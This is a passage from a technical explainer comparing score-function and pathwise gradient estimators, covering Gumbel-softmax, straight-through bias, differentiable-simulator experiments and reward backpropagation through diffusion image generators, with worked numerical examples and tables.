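The program can draw $x$ by any method and use this formula only for the derivative. With several continuous variables, infinitely many ways of moving the samples reproduce the change in the distribution. All of them give unbiased gradients, but with different variances. This method does not work for tokens, because the formula divides by a probability density and a choice from a fixed vocabulary has none.

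### The continuity condition

Schulman and colleagues state that the gradient can be moved inside the average only if the reward is a continuous function of $\theta$ for every fixed draw of the noise. The reward needn't be differentiable everywhere. A reward of $\max(x, 0)$ has a corner at zero, but a random draw almost never lands exactly there, and the slopes on either side account for the whole change in the average. A step function breaks the condition because it is discontinuous.

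Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that the pathwise estimate is unbiased, because some continuous functions climb from 0 to 1 while being flat almost everywhere. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) rule these out with stronger assumptions. They study control problems in which a policy acts on a simulated physical system over many steps. For the pathwise estimate to be unbiased, they require the cost function to have a continuous derivative and the system's response to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point the output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input. Their result for the score-function estimator allows jumps in both the response and the cost function.

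### Which estimator has the lower variance

Let $x$ be normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and let the reward be $x^2$. The average reward is $\mu^2+1$, so its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 2 at $\mu=1$. The pathwise estimate from one draw is $2x$, which has variance 4. The score at $\mu=1$ is $x-1$, so the score-function estimate is $x^2(x-1)$. Writing $x = 1+\epsilon$ turns this into $\epsilon + 2\epsilon^2 + \epsilon^3$, which also has mean 2 but has variance 30. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline lowers the variance to 18. The best constant baseline, which is 4, lowers it to 14, still 3.5 times the pathwise variance.

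If the reward is instead $\sin(50x)$, it goes through about eight full cycles within one standard deviation of $x$. The peaks and troughs cancel, so shifting the mean hardly affects the average reward, and the true gradient is zero to more than 500 decimal places. The pathwise estimate, $50\cos(50x)$, is correct on average, but it swings between −50 and 50 from draw to draw, and its variance is about 1,250. The score-function estimate is $\sin(50x)(x-1)$. Its variance is only about 0.5, because the sine stays between −1 and 1 however fast it oscillates.

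So neither estimator always has the lower variance. Mohamed and colleagues reach the same conclusion from plots for quadratic, exponential and cosine rewards, in which the ranking changes with the shape of the function. They give a bound that explains why, which limits the pathwise estimator's variance to a multiple of the square of the reward's Lipschitz constant, its greatest steepness. They also point out that a learned reward's steepness changes as the network trains, so the estimator that is better early in training may be worse later.

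That bound doesn't grow with the number of variables, which is a major advantage of the pathwise estimator. Suppose the reward is the sum of a hundred independent numbers, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and the trainer wants the gradient for the mean of one of them. The pathwise estimate is exactly 1 on every draw, because the derivative of the sum with respect to that number doesn't depend on the other ninety-nine. The score-function estimate multiplies that number's score by the whole sum and has a variance of 10,101, or 101 with the average reward as a baseline. Filler tokens caused the same problem in a long reply, and using the derivative removes it here.

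Long chains of dependent steps can cancel the pathwise estimator's advantage. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so if each step stretches small differences by 10%, a hundred steps stretch them almost 14,000-fold. Suh and colleagues prove that when total cost is bounded, the variance of the score-function estimate has an upper bound that grows with the numbers of steps and control inputs but doesn't depend on those derivatives. Their simulations with stiff springs and a double pendulum are consistent with this result.

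### A reward with a threshold

Suh and colleagues use a simple reward to show how the pathwise estimator fails at a jump. The policy has one parameter $\theta$, and the program adds standard normal noise $w$ to it. The reward is 1 if $\theta + w \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, which makes it a pass/fail verifier applied to a continuous answer.

When $\theta = -1$, the policy succeeds if $w$ is at least 1, which happens with probability 0.159. Raising $\theta$ slightly makes draws just below 1 succeed too, so the true gradient of the success probability is the normal density at 1, which is 0.242. But the pathwise estimate is zero on every draw, for the same reason as with sampled tokens, so averaging more draws doesn't correct it.

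The score-function estimate is the reward times $w$. It is zero on 84% of draws and equals $w$ on the rest. Among these successes $w$ averages about 1.52, so the mean of the estimate is 0.159 times 1.52, or 0.242. One draw has a standard deviation of 0.58, so reducing the noise to a tenth of the gradient takes nearly 600 draws. This is a poor estimator by most standards, but it is still far better than one that always returns zero.

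In the threshold example, the pathwise samples all agree, so choosing the estimator with the lower sample variance would select the wrong one. Suh and colleagues warn about this problem in methods that blend the two estimates to minimise variance. If the sample variances are $\hat\sigma_1^2$ for the pathwise estimate and $\hat\sigma_0^2$ for the score-function estimate, the blend with the least variance gives the pathwise estimate a weight of $\hat\sigma_0^2/(\hat\sigma_0^2+\hat\sigma_1^2)$. In the example this weight is 1, so the blend equals the pathwise estimate, which is zero.

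Their remedy is to limit the pathwise weight whenever the two estimates differ. To find the maximum weight, the user sets a tolerance for the total error, subtracts a confidence bound on the error of the score-function estimate, and divides the remainder by the distance between the estimates. With a tolerance of 0.1, a confidence bound of 0.05 and a distance of 0.242, the pathwise estimate gets a weight of at most 0.21. If the confidence bound exceeds the tolerance, the rule uses only the score-function estimate.

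### Steep approximations and "empirical bias"

One fix is to replace the jump with a steep ramp, so that the reward is 0 below $-\nu/2$, 1 above $\nu/2$, and linear in between. This function is continuous, so the pathwise estimator is unbiased for the gradient of its expected value.

With $\nu = 0.001$, about one draw in 4,100 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. The slope is zero everywhere else. The average slope is 0.242, as it should be. However, a batch of a hundred draws has a 98% chance of missing the ramp completely, in which case all hundred slopes are zero, as they are with the step.

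Suh and colleagues say an estimator has *empirical bias* if, with probability at least $1-\beta$, its values stay within a distance $S of some typical value, and that typical value is at least $\Delta$ away from the true mean. For the ramp, $\beta$ is about 0.00024, $\Delta$ is 0.242 and $S$ is zero. A small $\beta$ makes the true variance large, because rare, enormous values have to bring the average to the true mean. Samples nearly always miss those values, so the sample variance is nearly always too small.

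The width of the ramp makes a great difference at $\theta = -1$:

| Estimator and reward | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one draw | Chance that 100 draws are all zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise, step | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Pathwise, ramp 0.001 wide | 0.242 | 15.6 | 98% |
| Pathwise, ramp 0.1 wide | 0.242 | 1.54 | 9% |
| Pathwise, ramp 2 wide | 0.239 | 0.25 | Practically none |
| Score-function, step | 0.242 | 0.58 | Practically none |

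The ramp of width 2 loses about 1% in accuracy but has less than half the noise of the score-function estimate. Smoothing can therefore help if it is gradual relative to the noise. But a gradual ramp gives partial credit to answers that the verifier would reject, and the error is not guaranteed to stay near 1% for a more complicated reward.

A judge read through its token probabilities is a narrow ramp of this kind when it is nearly always certain of its verdict.

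### Gumbel-softmax

The choice of a token can also be written as a function of the parameters and independent noise. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy's probability for token $i$. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the program draws $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. It then picks the token with the largest value of $\log \pi_i + g_i$. The values $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, so the program picks token $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$.

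But the final step, picking the largest value, is another threshold rule. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace that step with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log\pi_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log\pi_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

The result is a soft token, a list of positive weights that add up to 1. The grader receives the average of the token embeddings under these weights. *The Concrete Distribution* independently introduced the same construction in the same year, 2016.

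The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the soft token comes to a single choice. Return to the fraction question, treat each of the three replies as one token, and suppose the noise comes out at 0.2 for "1/2", 0.9 for "1/4" and −0.3 for "0.5". The totals $\log\pi_i + g_i$ are −0.49, −0.30 and −1.91, so ordinary sampling would return "1/4". The soft versions of the same draw are:

| Temperature | Weight on "1/2" | Weight on "1/4" | Weight on "0.5" | Sensitivity of the first weight to the score of "1/2" |
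|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0000006 |

At a high temperature the gradient is well behaved, but the grader scores a blend of three answers that the policy would never write. At a low temperature the blend is almost a real token. The derivative is then nearly zero for this draw, but it would be huge for a draw in which two tokens nearly tied, as with the narrow ramp. As the temperature falls to zero, the bias disappears and the variance grows without limit.

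*The Concrete Distribution* describes the gradient as biased for the original discrete objective and unbiased for a continuous surrogate. The two 2016 papers differ on how to set the temperature. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, although a fixed value of 1 was good enough on one of their tasks. In the experiments in *The Concrete Distribution*, lowering or tuning the temperature did not appear to matter much.

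### The straight-through rule and its sign error

Some graders accept only real tokens, and a policy that reads its own soft tokens gets inputs unlike those it was trained on. The straight-through estimator avoids both problems by computing the reward from a hard token in the forward pass and using the soft token's derivative in the backward pass. This takes one line of code, which adds the soft token to the hard one and subtracts a copy of the soft token that is treated as a constant. The result has the hard token's value and the soft token's derivative.

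*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. His version was for units that output 0 or 1, and it treats the threshold as the identity function when computing gradients. The name now covers several rules. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude replacement of a derivative by 1 from a rule that has a justification. The true gradient depends on the difference between the reward at 1 and the reward at 0, and this rule approximates that difference linearly, using the reward's slope at the sampled value.

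A straight line can be a bad approximation. Take a binary token $b$ that equals 1 with probability $p = 0.2$, and let the reward be $(b - 0.45)^2$. The reward is 0.3025 for $b=1$ and 0.2025 for $b=0$, so the expected reward rises by 0.1 per unit of $p$ and the policy should always make $b=1$ more likely. The straight-through estimate, in the form that *MuProp* (2015) uses, multiplies the gradient of $p$ by the slope $2(b - 0.45)$. The slope is −0.9 at $b=0$ and 1.1 at $b=1$. Its average is

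$$0.8 \times (-0.9) + 0.2 \times 1.1 = -0.5.$$

The average has the wrong sign and five times the right magnitude. Following it in training would push $p$ down to zero and end at a reward of 0.2025, when 0.3025 was available. More samples would reduce the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

Here is how the other estimators do on the same token, always per unit of $p$:

| Estimator | Average (the truth is 0.10) | Standard deviation of one sample |
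|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | −0.31 | 0.91 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.7 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Score-function, average reward as baseline | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Gumbel-softmax at temperature 1 also gives a gradient with the wrong sign. The sign is correct only below a temperature of roughly 0.17, where a single sample is noisier than the plain score-function estimate. One binary token is the easiest case for the score-function estimator, so the last row is weak evidence about its performance on a thousand-token reply. The example does show that bias can reverse the gradient's sign, which is worse than a loss of precision.

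The function comes from *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017), where it is a loss to minimise, so the best policy always outputs 0. In their experiment, training with the Gumbel-softmax estimator settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, and only the unbiased estimators reached the optimum. They add that a lower temperature was enough to get an acceptable answer in this simple problem.

The 2013 paper's claim that straight-through "has the right sign" for a single layer holds if the reward only rises or only falls from $b=0$ to $b=1$. In the example, the reward falls until $b=0.45$ and then rises, so its slope at $b=0$ points away from the better token. The 2013 paper offers no guarantee for deeper networks.

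Researchers keep using these estimators because they often work. Jang and colleagues trained small networks with discrete hidden units to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way units, the loss was 73.1 for the score-function estimator, 61.8 for straight-through and 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax, where lower is better. *MuProp* also reports that straight-through does well in practice, though its own unbiased method clearly beat it on some tasks. But in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), using the identity version in a hidden layer kept test accuracy below roughly 93%. Accuracy passed 98% with a different estimator in the hidden layer and straight-through only at the output.

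In the digit experiment, the layers that received the soft samples were being trained at the same time, so training could correct a misleading slope between two discrete values. The trainer freezes a reward model before training the policy, so any misleading slopes in the reward model stay as they are.

### Slopes between tokens

A reward model learns from replies made of real tokens. Those replies constrain its score at the points where real tokens lie, and say nothing direct about the space in between. The binary example makes this exact. Compare two reward models:

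$$R_1(b) = (b-0.45)^2, \qquad R_2(b) = 0.2025 + 0.1\,b.$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ both return 0.2025 for $b=0$ and 0.3025 for $b=1$, so no test on real text could distinguish them, and every policy has the same expected reward under both. But the straight-through average at $p=0.2$ is −0.5 with $R_1$ and +0.1, the correct value, with $R_2$.

Their difference is $b(1-b)$, which is zero at both tokens. Adding a multiple $c\,b(1-b)$ to a reward leaves every score on real text unchanged but shifts the straight-through average at $p=0.2$ by $0.6c$, so some choice of $c$ gives the average any value we like. The scores on real text therefore don't determine the reward's slope between tokens, even if the reward model ranks every possible reply perfectly.

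Unlike an arbitrary function, a trained network may well vary smoothly between similar words because of its architecture. If "good" and "great" have nearby embeddings and the score changes almost linearly from one to the other, the slope at "good" is a fair guide to the effect of replacing it with "great". Only experiments that train text models through a reward model can test whether particular networks behave this way. Hu and colleagues' surrogate depends on this behaviour, as does any method that feeds the reward model a mixture of embeddings. The score-function estimator uses scores only for actual tokens, so it gives the same answer for $R_1$ and $R_2$.

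### Removing the bias

Tucker and colleagues use the soft token's derivative without biasing the gradient estimate. Their estimator starts from the score-function estimate on hard tokens and uses the soft reward only as a baseline. Unlike an ordinary baseline, this one depends on the token chosen, so subtracting it would bias the estimate. Pathwise terms cancel that bias exactly.

For one binary token, let $b$ be the hard token and $s$ the soft token from the same noise. The program then draws fresh noise from among the values that would have produced the same $b$, and computes a second soft token $\tilde{s}$ from it. The estimate is

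$$\left[f(b) - \eta f(\tilde{s})\right]\nabla\log p(b) + \eta\,\nabla f(s) - \eta\,\nabla f(\tilde{s}).$$

With $\eta = 0$ this is the plain score-function estimator. The terms with $\eta$ average to zero at any temperature, however the reward behaves between tokens. They cancel much of the noise when the soft reward tracks the hard one; otherwise the updates are noisier but still move in the right direction on average. Since neither $\eta$ nor the temperature affects the average, Tucker and colleagues tune both during training to minimise the variance.

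In Tucker and colleagues' experiments, a step of the method takes about twice as much computation as a step of Gumbel-softmax. For a chain of dependent choices, the direct version needs a separate pass through the network for each choice, which would mean a thousand passes for a thousand-token reply. Tucker and colleagues discuss alternatives that need less computation. They also suggest replacing the reward with a learned, differentiable prediction of it, which would extend the method to reinforcement learning with a black-box reward.

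### Both estimators in one computation

Many computations contain both kinds of step, and a trainer can use a different estimator for each. Schulman and colleagues give the rule. If $\theta$ affects both the distribution of a random quantity $z$ and the reward computed from it, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}[f(z,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta f(z,\theta) + f(z,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\right].$$

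The first term is the ordinary derivative with the sample held still, and the second is the score-function term. The reference-answer reward has both.

For instance, suppose a policy chooses a token $b$, which is 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, and a continuous value $x = \theta + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is independent standard normal noise. The reward is $bx$, whose average is $p\theta$. The derivative of this average is $p + \theta p(1-p)$, or 0.93 at $\theta = 1$. The pathwise term captures the effect of $\theta$ on $x$ and contributes $p$, the average of $b$, which is 0.73. The score-function term captures the effect of $\theta$ on the probability that $b=1$ and contributes $\theta p(1-p)$, which is 0.20. A program that backpropagated only through $x$ would miss about a fifth of the gradient and raise no error.

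For larger computations, Schulman and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every quantity, some random and some computed from others by a fixed formula. If $\theta$ reaches a random node through fixed formulas alone, that node adds a score-function term to the gradient, which is the gradient of its log-probability times the sum of all the rewards it influences. A reward adds an ordinary derivative if $\theta$ reaches it without passing through a random node. Standard software can compute the whole gradient by differentiating a single sum, made up of these log-probabilities, each multiplied by its total reward held constant, and the directly reachable rewards. Anything that $\theta$ reaches only through random nodes needs no derivative.

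The KL penalty averages $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over replies from $\pi_\theta$, so its gradient has two terms, because $\theta$ appears in both the sampling and the logarithm. The score-function term is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The ordinary derivative of the log-ratio is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ alone, which averages to zero over these replies. A program that samples replies from the current policy and only differentiates their log-ratios omits the score-function term, so its penalty adds noise to the update and, on average, doesn't pull the policy toward $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

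Roeder, Wu and Duvenaud (2017), in *Sticking the Landing*, also use the fact that the score averages to zero, but in models with continuous samples. The gradient of a log-ratio splits into a term that passes through the sample and a score term. Dropping the score term keeps the estimate unbiased and sends its variance to zero when the two distributions in the ratio match. When they differ, dropping it can increase the variance, because the score term sometimes cancels noise in the other term.

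Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, apply the combination to control tasks in which the actions are discrete and the states continuous, such as pushing a cart left or right to balance a pole. Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h(x_t,a_t)$ the state that follows. Their estimator passes a derivative from each state to the next:

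$$\nabla_\theta x_{t+1} = \nabla_x h\,\nabla_\theta x_t + h\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t) + \nabla_x\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x_t)\,\nabla_\theta x_t\right).$$

The term with $\nabla_x h$ is pathwise and carries earlier changes forward through the physics. The terms in brackets are scores, and they account for changes in the action's probability caused by changes in the policy and in the state it reacts to. The estimate is unbiased for a simplified problem in which each step leads to the average of the states that the possible actions would produce. A cart's position and speed can be averaged this way, but in text generation the state is the text so far, and two different texts have no average unless the trainer reintroduces soft tokens.

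## Experiments in simulators and image generators

The forces applied to a simulated robot and the pixel values from an image generator are real numbers, so a trainer can compare the policies that the score-function and pathwise estimators find on the same task without using soft tokens. The pathwise estimator learned much faster on smooth tasks and in image generation. Contact between objects often made it fail, and long chains of computation made it noisy.

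### Simulated objects in contact

Suh and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the control inputs in every task. Both estimators therefore approximate the gradient of the same quantity, the cost averaged over that noise, so the smoothing favors neither.

One task is to throw a ball as far as possible with a wall in the way. Over some range of angles, the distance hardly changes, so optimization with the pathwise estimator stalls. The score-function estimator still makes progress because some of the noisy throws use angles outside that range. In another task, a ball has to transfer as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. With the pathwise estimator, the aim shifts until the ball misses the bar, and the optimization never recovers. The score-function estimator leads to an aim safely short of the point where the ball would miss.

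The third task has no discontinuity. One block pushes another towards a goal over 200 time steps, and a simulated spring keeps the two from overlapping. The pathwise estimator did better when the spring was soft (stiffness 10), but the score-function estimator did better when it was stiff (stiffness 1,000). A stiff spring makes the derivatives large, so the pathwise estimates vary widely.

Friction and impacts reintroduce the jumps. When one object had to drag another by friction, optimization with the pathwise estimator improved faster at first, then got worse once one object slid off the other. In a tennis-like game, a policy with 21 parameters moved a paddle to bounce balls to a target. The policy trained with the pathwise estimator still missed many balls, while the one trained with the score-function estimator succeeded.

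In the tasks with jumps, the two estimators differed in the solutions they reached as well as in speed. More training would not have fixed the pathwise policy, because the pathwise estimates left out the effect of the jumps.

Suh and colleagues' blended estimator, which caps the pathwise weight when the two estimates disagree, avoided these failures. It matched the better estimator on both pushing tasks and learned slightly faster than the score-function estimator on friction and tennis. It computes the two estimates from separate simulated runs. Its confidence bound requires knowing limits on the total cost and on the policy's derivatives in advance. Differentiating a simulator takes more computation than running it, so learning from fewer samples doesn't always save time.

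### Whether bias or variance is the main obstacle

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran these tasks and confirmed the failures. Weighting the estimates by sample variance alone also failed near jumps. But they found that the capped blend needs a new error tolerance for almost every task, from 0.005 for the ball and wall to at least ten million for stiff pushing. Part of that range comes from the different units of the tasks' cost functions. The number of samples also matters. With the same tolerance but ten throws per estimate instead of a thousand, the blend excluded the pathwise estimate even where it was accurate.

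Their replacement, DDCG, checks whether the pathwise derivatives can account for the variation in the reward. Let $\hat v$ be the sample variance of the derivatives, $\varepsilon_v$ an allowance for sampling error, $\overline{\nabla f}$ the average derivative, $\mathbb{V}[f]$ the variance of the reward, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The test is

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \;\ge\; \frac{2(1-c)\,\mathbb{V}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\big\|\overline{\nabla f}\big\|^2.$$

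If the test passes, DDCG weights the two estimates by inverse variance, with no cap; otherwise, it uses only the score-function estimate. The constant $c$ sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic function. For a quadratic reward, the two sides of the test are equal at $c=0$.

Two rewards from the theory show how the test works at $c=0.3$. For the reward $x^2$ with mean 1 and unit noise, the derivatives have variance 4, the reward has variance 6, and the average derivative is 2. The right side is $8.4 - 8 = 0.4$, so the test passes. For the pass/fail threshold at $\theta=-1$, the reward has variance 0.134, but every derivative is zero because the reward changes only at a jump. The left side is zero and the right side is 0.19, so the test correctly fails.

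The test needs fewer samples than the cap because it doesn't use the noisy score-function estimate. In a linear problem with 128 parameters, the score-function estimate needed about 65 times as many samples as the reward variance to reach the same relative precision. DDCG solved all the optimisation tasks with $c=0.3$, and other values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about as well.

Onoda and colleagues then tested whether jumps matter on standard robotics benchmarks. They used CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and two walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. They raised the contact stiffness tenfold for Ant and fiftyfold for Hopper. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, applies inverse-variance weighting separately to each time step and each component of the action, without trying to detect jumps. Separate weights help because an early action can affect many later contacts,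 which can make its derivative much noisier than that of an action near the end. IVW-H estimates the variances across simulated robots that are already running in parallel, so it needs no extra simulation.

IVW-H earned the highest reward on Ant and improved on ordinary inverse-variance weighting on Hopper. GIPPO, an earlier method that reduces the weight of unreliable simulator derivatives, matched ordinary weighting on Ant and failed on Hopper. At the normal stiffness, all three methods worked.

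The results for the two estimators and for inverse-variance weighting are as follows:

| Task | Difficulty | Pathwise alone | Score-function alone | Inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and wall | Jump and flat region | Gets stuck | Finds the best solution | Inaccurate near the jump |
| Momentum transfer | Jump | Misses the bar | Finds a safe solution | Struggles at the jump |
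| Pushing, soft spring | None | Better | Worse | Matches pathwise |
| Pushing, stiff spring | Large derivatives | Worse | Better | Works |
| Friction | Jump | Fast start, then fails | Works | Stalls |
| Tennis | Jumps | Misses many balls | Works | Stalls |
| CartPole | None | Works | Worse | Works |
| Ant, stiffer contact | Large derivatives | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Hopper, stiffer contact | Large derivatives | Worst of the three | Better than pathwise | Good |

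The two papers disagree about which of these tasks are typical. Suh and colleagues believe that jumps or near-jumps are unavoidable in many hard control problems, so a trainer must guard against bias. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance is usually the bigger problem on the benchmarks. They point out that the capped blend did not consistently beat ordinary weighting on Ant or Hopper at any tolerance from 10 to a million.

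That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cap is the bias detector they had just criticised as noisy and hard to tune. They did not run DDCG, their better detector, on these benchmarks. Raising the contact stiffness also mainly makes derivatives larger, so it tests variance. The results show that a trainer can do well on these robots without detecting jumps, but not that detecting jumps would be useless there, and they don't overturn the failures on friction and tennis.

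### Passing a reward gradient through an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. It starts from a random array $x_T$, typically with $T=50$. At each step a neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise that remains, and the sampling program removes part of it. With the common DDIM sampler, a step is

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t),$$

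where $c$ is the text prompt, $\hat x_0$ is the current guess at the finished image, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule. DDIM draws random numbers only once, at the start. The image is therefore a differentiable function of the parameters and of noise that doesn't depend on them, as reparameterisation requires.

If the reward is a neural network that reads the image, the trainer can backpropagate from the reward to the last denoising step and on through the earlier ones. The derivative of the image builds up as

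$$\frac{d x_{t-1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\,\frac{d x_t}{d\theta}.$$

The first term is the effect of the parameters on this step, and the second carries forward their effect on all the earlier steps.

This calculation needs the intermediate values of every network call. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, put the memory needed for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, at about 20 gigabytes for one call and 1 terabyte for the whole chain. They halved this by freezing the original 800 million weights and training about 800,000 new ones, arranged as pairs of small matrices (LoRA adapters). Gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few intermediate values and recomputes the others during the backward pass, then cut memory use from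 512 gigabytes to 15. This roughly doubled the processing for each training step, but everything fitted on one graphics processor.

A trainer can also backpropagate through only part of the sampling chain. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call their method DRaFT and its truncated form DRaFT-$K$. DRaFT-$K$ runs all 50 steps but treats $x_K$ as a constant, so the derivative passes through only the last $K$ steps. With $K=1$, it needs no checkpointing. The truncated gradient is biased because it ignores the parameters' effect on the first $50-K$ steps.

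### The score-function alternative

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid differentiating the reward. Nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly, but a sampler that adds Gaussian noise at every step gives each step a simple probability. Their method, DDPO, treats each step as an action, much like a token in a reply:

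$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

A second version reuses images from a slightly older model, with probability ratios and clipping like those in GRPO.

All the denoising steps share one final reward, so the gradient estimate is noisy in the same way as the estimate for a long reply. The sampled noise is also high-dimensional. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 × 512 image with 16,384 numbers and denoises all of them at every step, so 50 steps use about 800,000 random numbers for each reward.

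Score-function gradients work with any reward, including one that can't be differentiated. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as the reward to train an image generator to produce smaller or larger files. They also had a vision-language model describe each image and rewarded the similarity between its description and the prompt. Because the description is sampled text, this reward can't be differentiated with respect to the image. Clark and colleagues used pathwise gradients, so to train on JPEG compression they had to write a differentiable version of the algorithm and change the reward from file size to the error after compression and decompression.

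### Rewards reached and images used

DDPO and DRaFT can both train on the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10 and was trained on 176,000 human ratings. Clark and colleagues report that DDPO scored 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DDPO's developers obtained that figure in a rerun, because a bug had affected the aesthetic scores they first published. DRaFT's small runs used 2,000 steps of four images each, or 8,000 images. Clark and colleagues report that their methods maximised this reward more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

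Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each method for 100 epochs, using either the aesthetic predictor or Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a network trained on about 798,000 human choices between images. Their pathwise method is AlignProp. They also tested reward-weighted regression, which trains the model to imitate its own images, giving more weight to those with high rewards.

| Reward and prompts | Before training | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO | AlignProp |
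|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic, training prompts | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Aesthetic, new prompts | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four processors. The table compares scores after equal numbers of epochs, so it doesn't show what score DDPO would eventually have reached. But the gap in speed is too large for small differences in tuning to explain, and two separate groups found it.

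Human raters also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's, choosing them 82.4% of the time for quality and 63.6% of the time for matching the prompt. So the higher reward was not just an artefact of the reward model, at least at that stage of training.

### How much of the chain to differentiate

The two pathwise papers disagree about truncation. Both report HPSv2 scores, although Prabhudesai and colleagues' scale is about ten times as large:

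| Steps differentiated | Clark and colleagues | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.270 | 2.74 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 | 2.91 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 | Not tried |
| Last 10 | 0.343 | 3.14 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 | Not tried |
| All 50 | 0.303 | No score given |
| Random number from 0 to 50 | Not tried | 3.30 |

Clark and colleagues got their worst training results from the full, unbiased gradient. They found that gradients grow very large as $K$ increases, the problem of stretched differences in long chains. Limiting the size of the gradient helped but didn't close the gap. Beyond 30 steps, the gradient was nearly at right angles to the one-step gradient.

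DRaFT-LV, the best of the DRaFT methods, backpropagates through only the last denoising step and reduces the noise in the gradient. It adds fresh noise to the finished image, removes it in one step, and sums the gradients from two such repetitions. DRaFT-LV scored 0.354 and learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1, with around 10% more computation. Training on the last step also changed the whole image, because the same weights run at every step. The new weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

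When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated the full chain, the model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. They therefore draw $K$ at random for each update. Scaling up the terms that are included less often can remove the bias of random truncation entirely, but their formula has no such scaling, so the method truncates gradually and remains biased. On average, the last step counts in full, the middle step about half, and the first step hardly at all.

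Their poor result for one step, 0.291 after rescaling, is hard to reconcile with Clark and colleagues' good one, 0.347. The two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion, different prompts and different amounts of training, any of which could be responsible. Both groups found that backpropagating through all 50 steps every time works badly, so that conclusion is safer.

### Collapse and over-optimisation

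Clark and colleagues saw the images improve at first and then become nearly identical. Randomly switching off parts of the aesthetic predictor did not prevent this, even at a rate of 95%. Rewarding differences between images in a batch made them more varied but lowered the aesthetic score.

The models also learned tendencies specific to their reward. A model trained on human preferences added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A model trained to make images hard to compress drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Clark and colleagues also used an image classifier as the reward and trained the generator to make pictures of mice that the classifier labelled as cats. The mice kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures.

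Testing on a second reward gives a rough measure of overfitting. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.347 when it trained on HPSv2, but only to 0.288, less than a quarter of that gain, when it trained on PickScore, a different model of human preferences. To reduce overfitting, Clark and colleagues tried stopping early, adding a KL penalty, and shrinking the trained adapters towards zero. Shrinking the adapters worked best.

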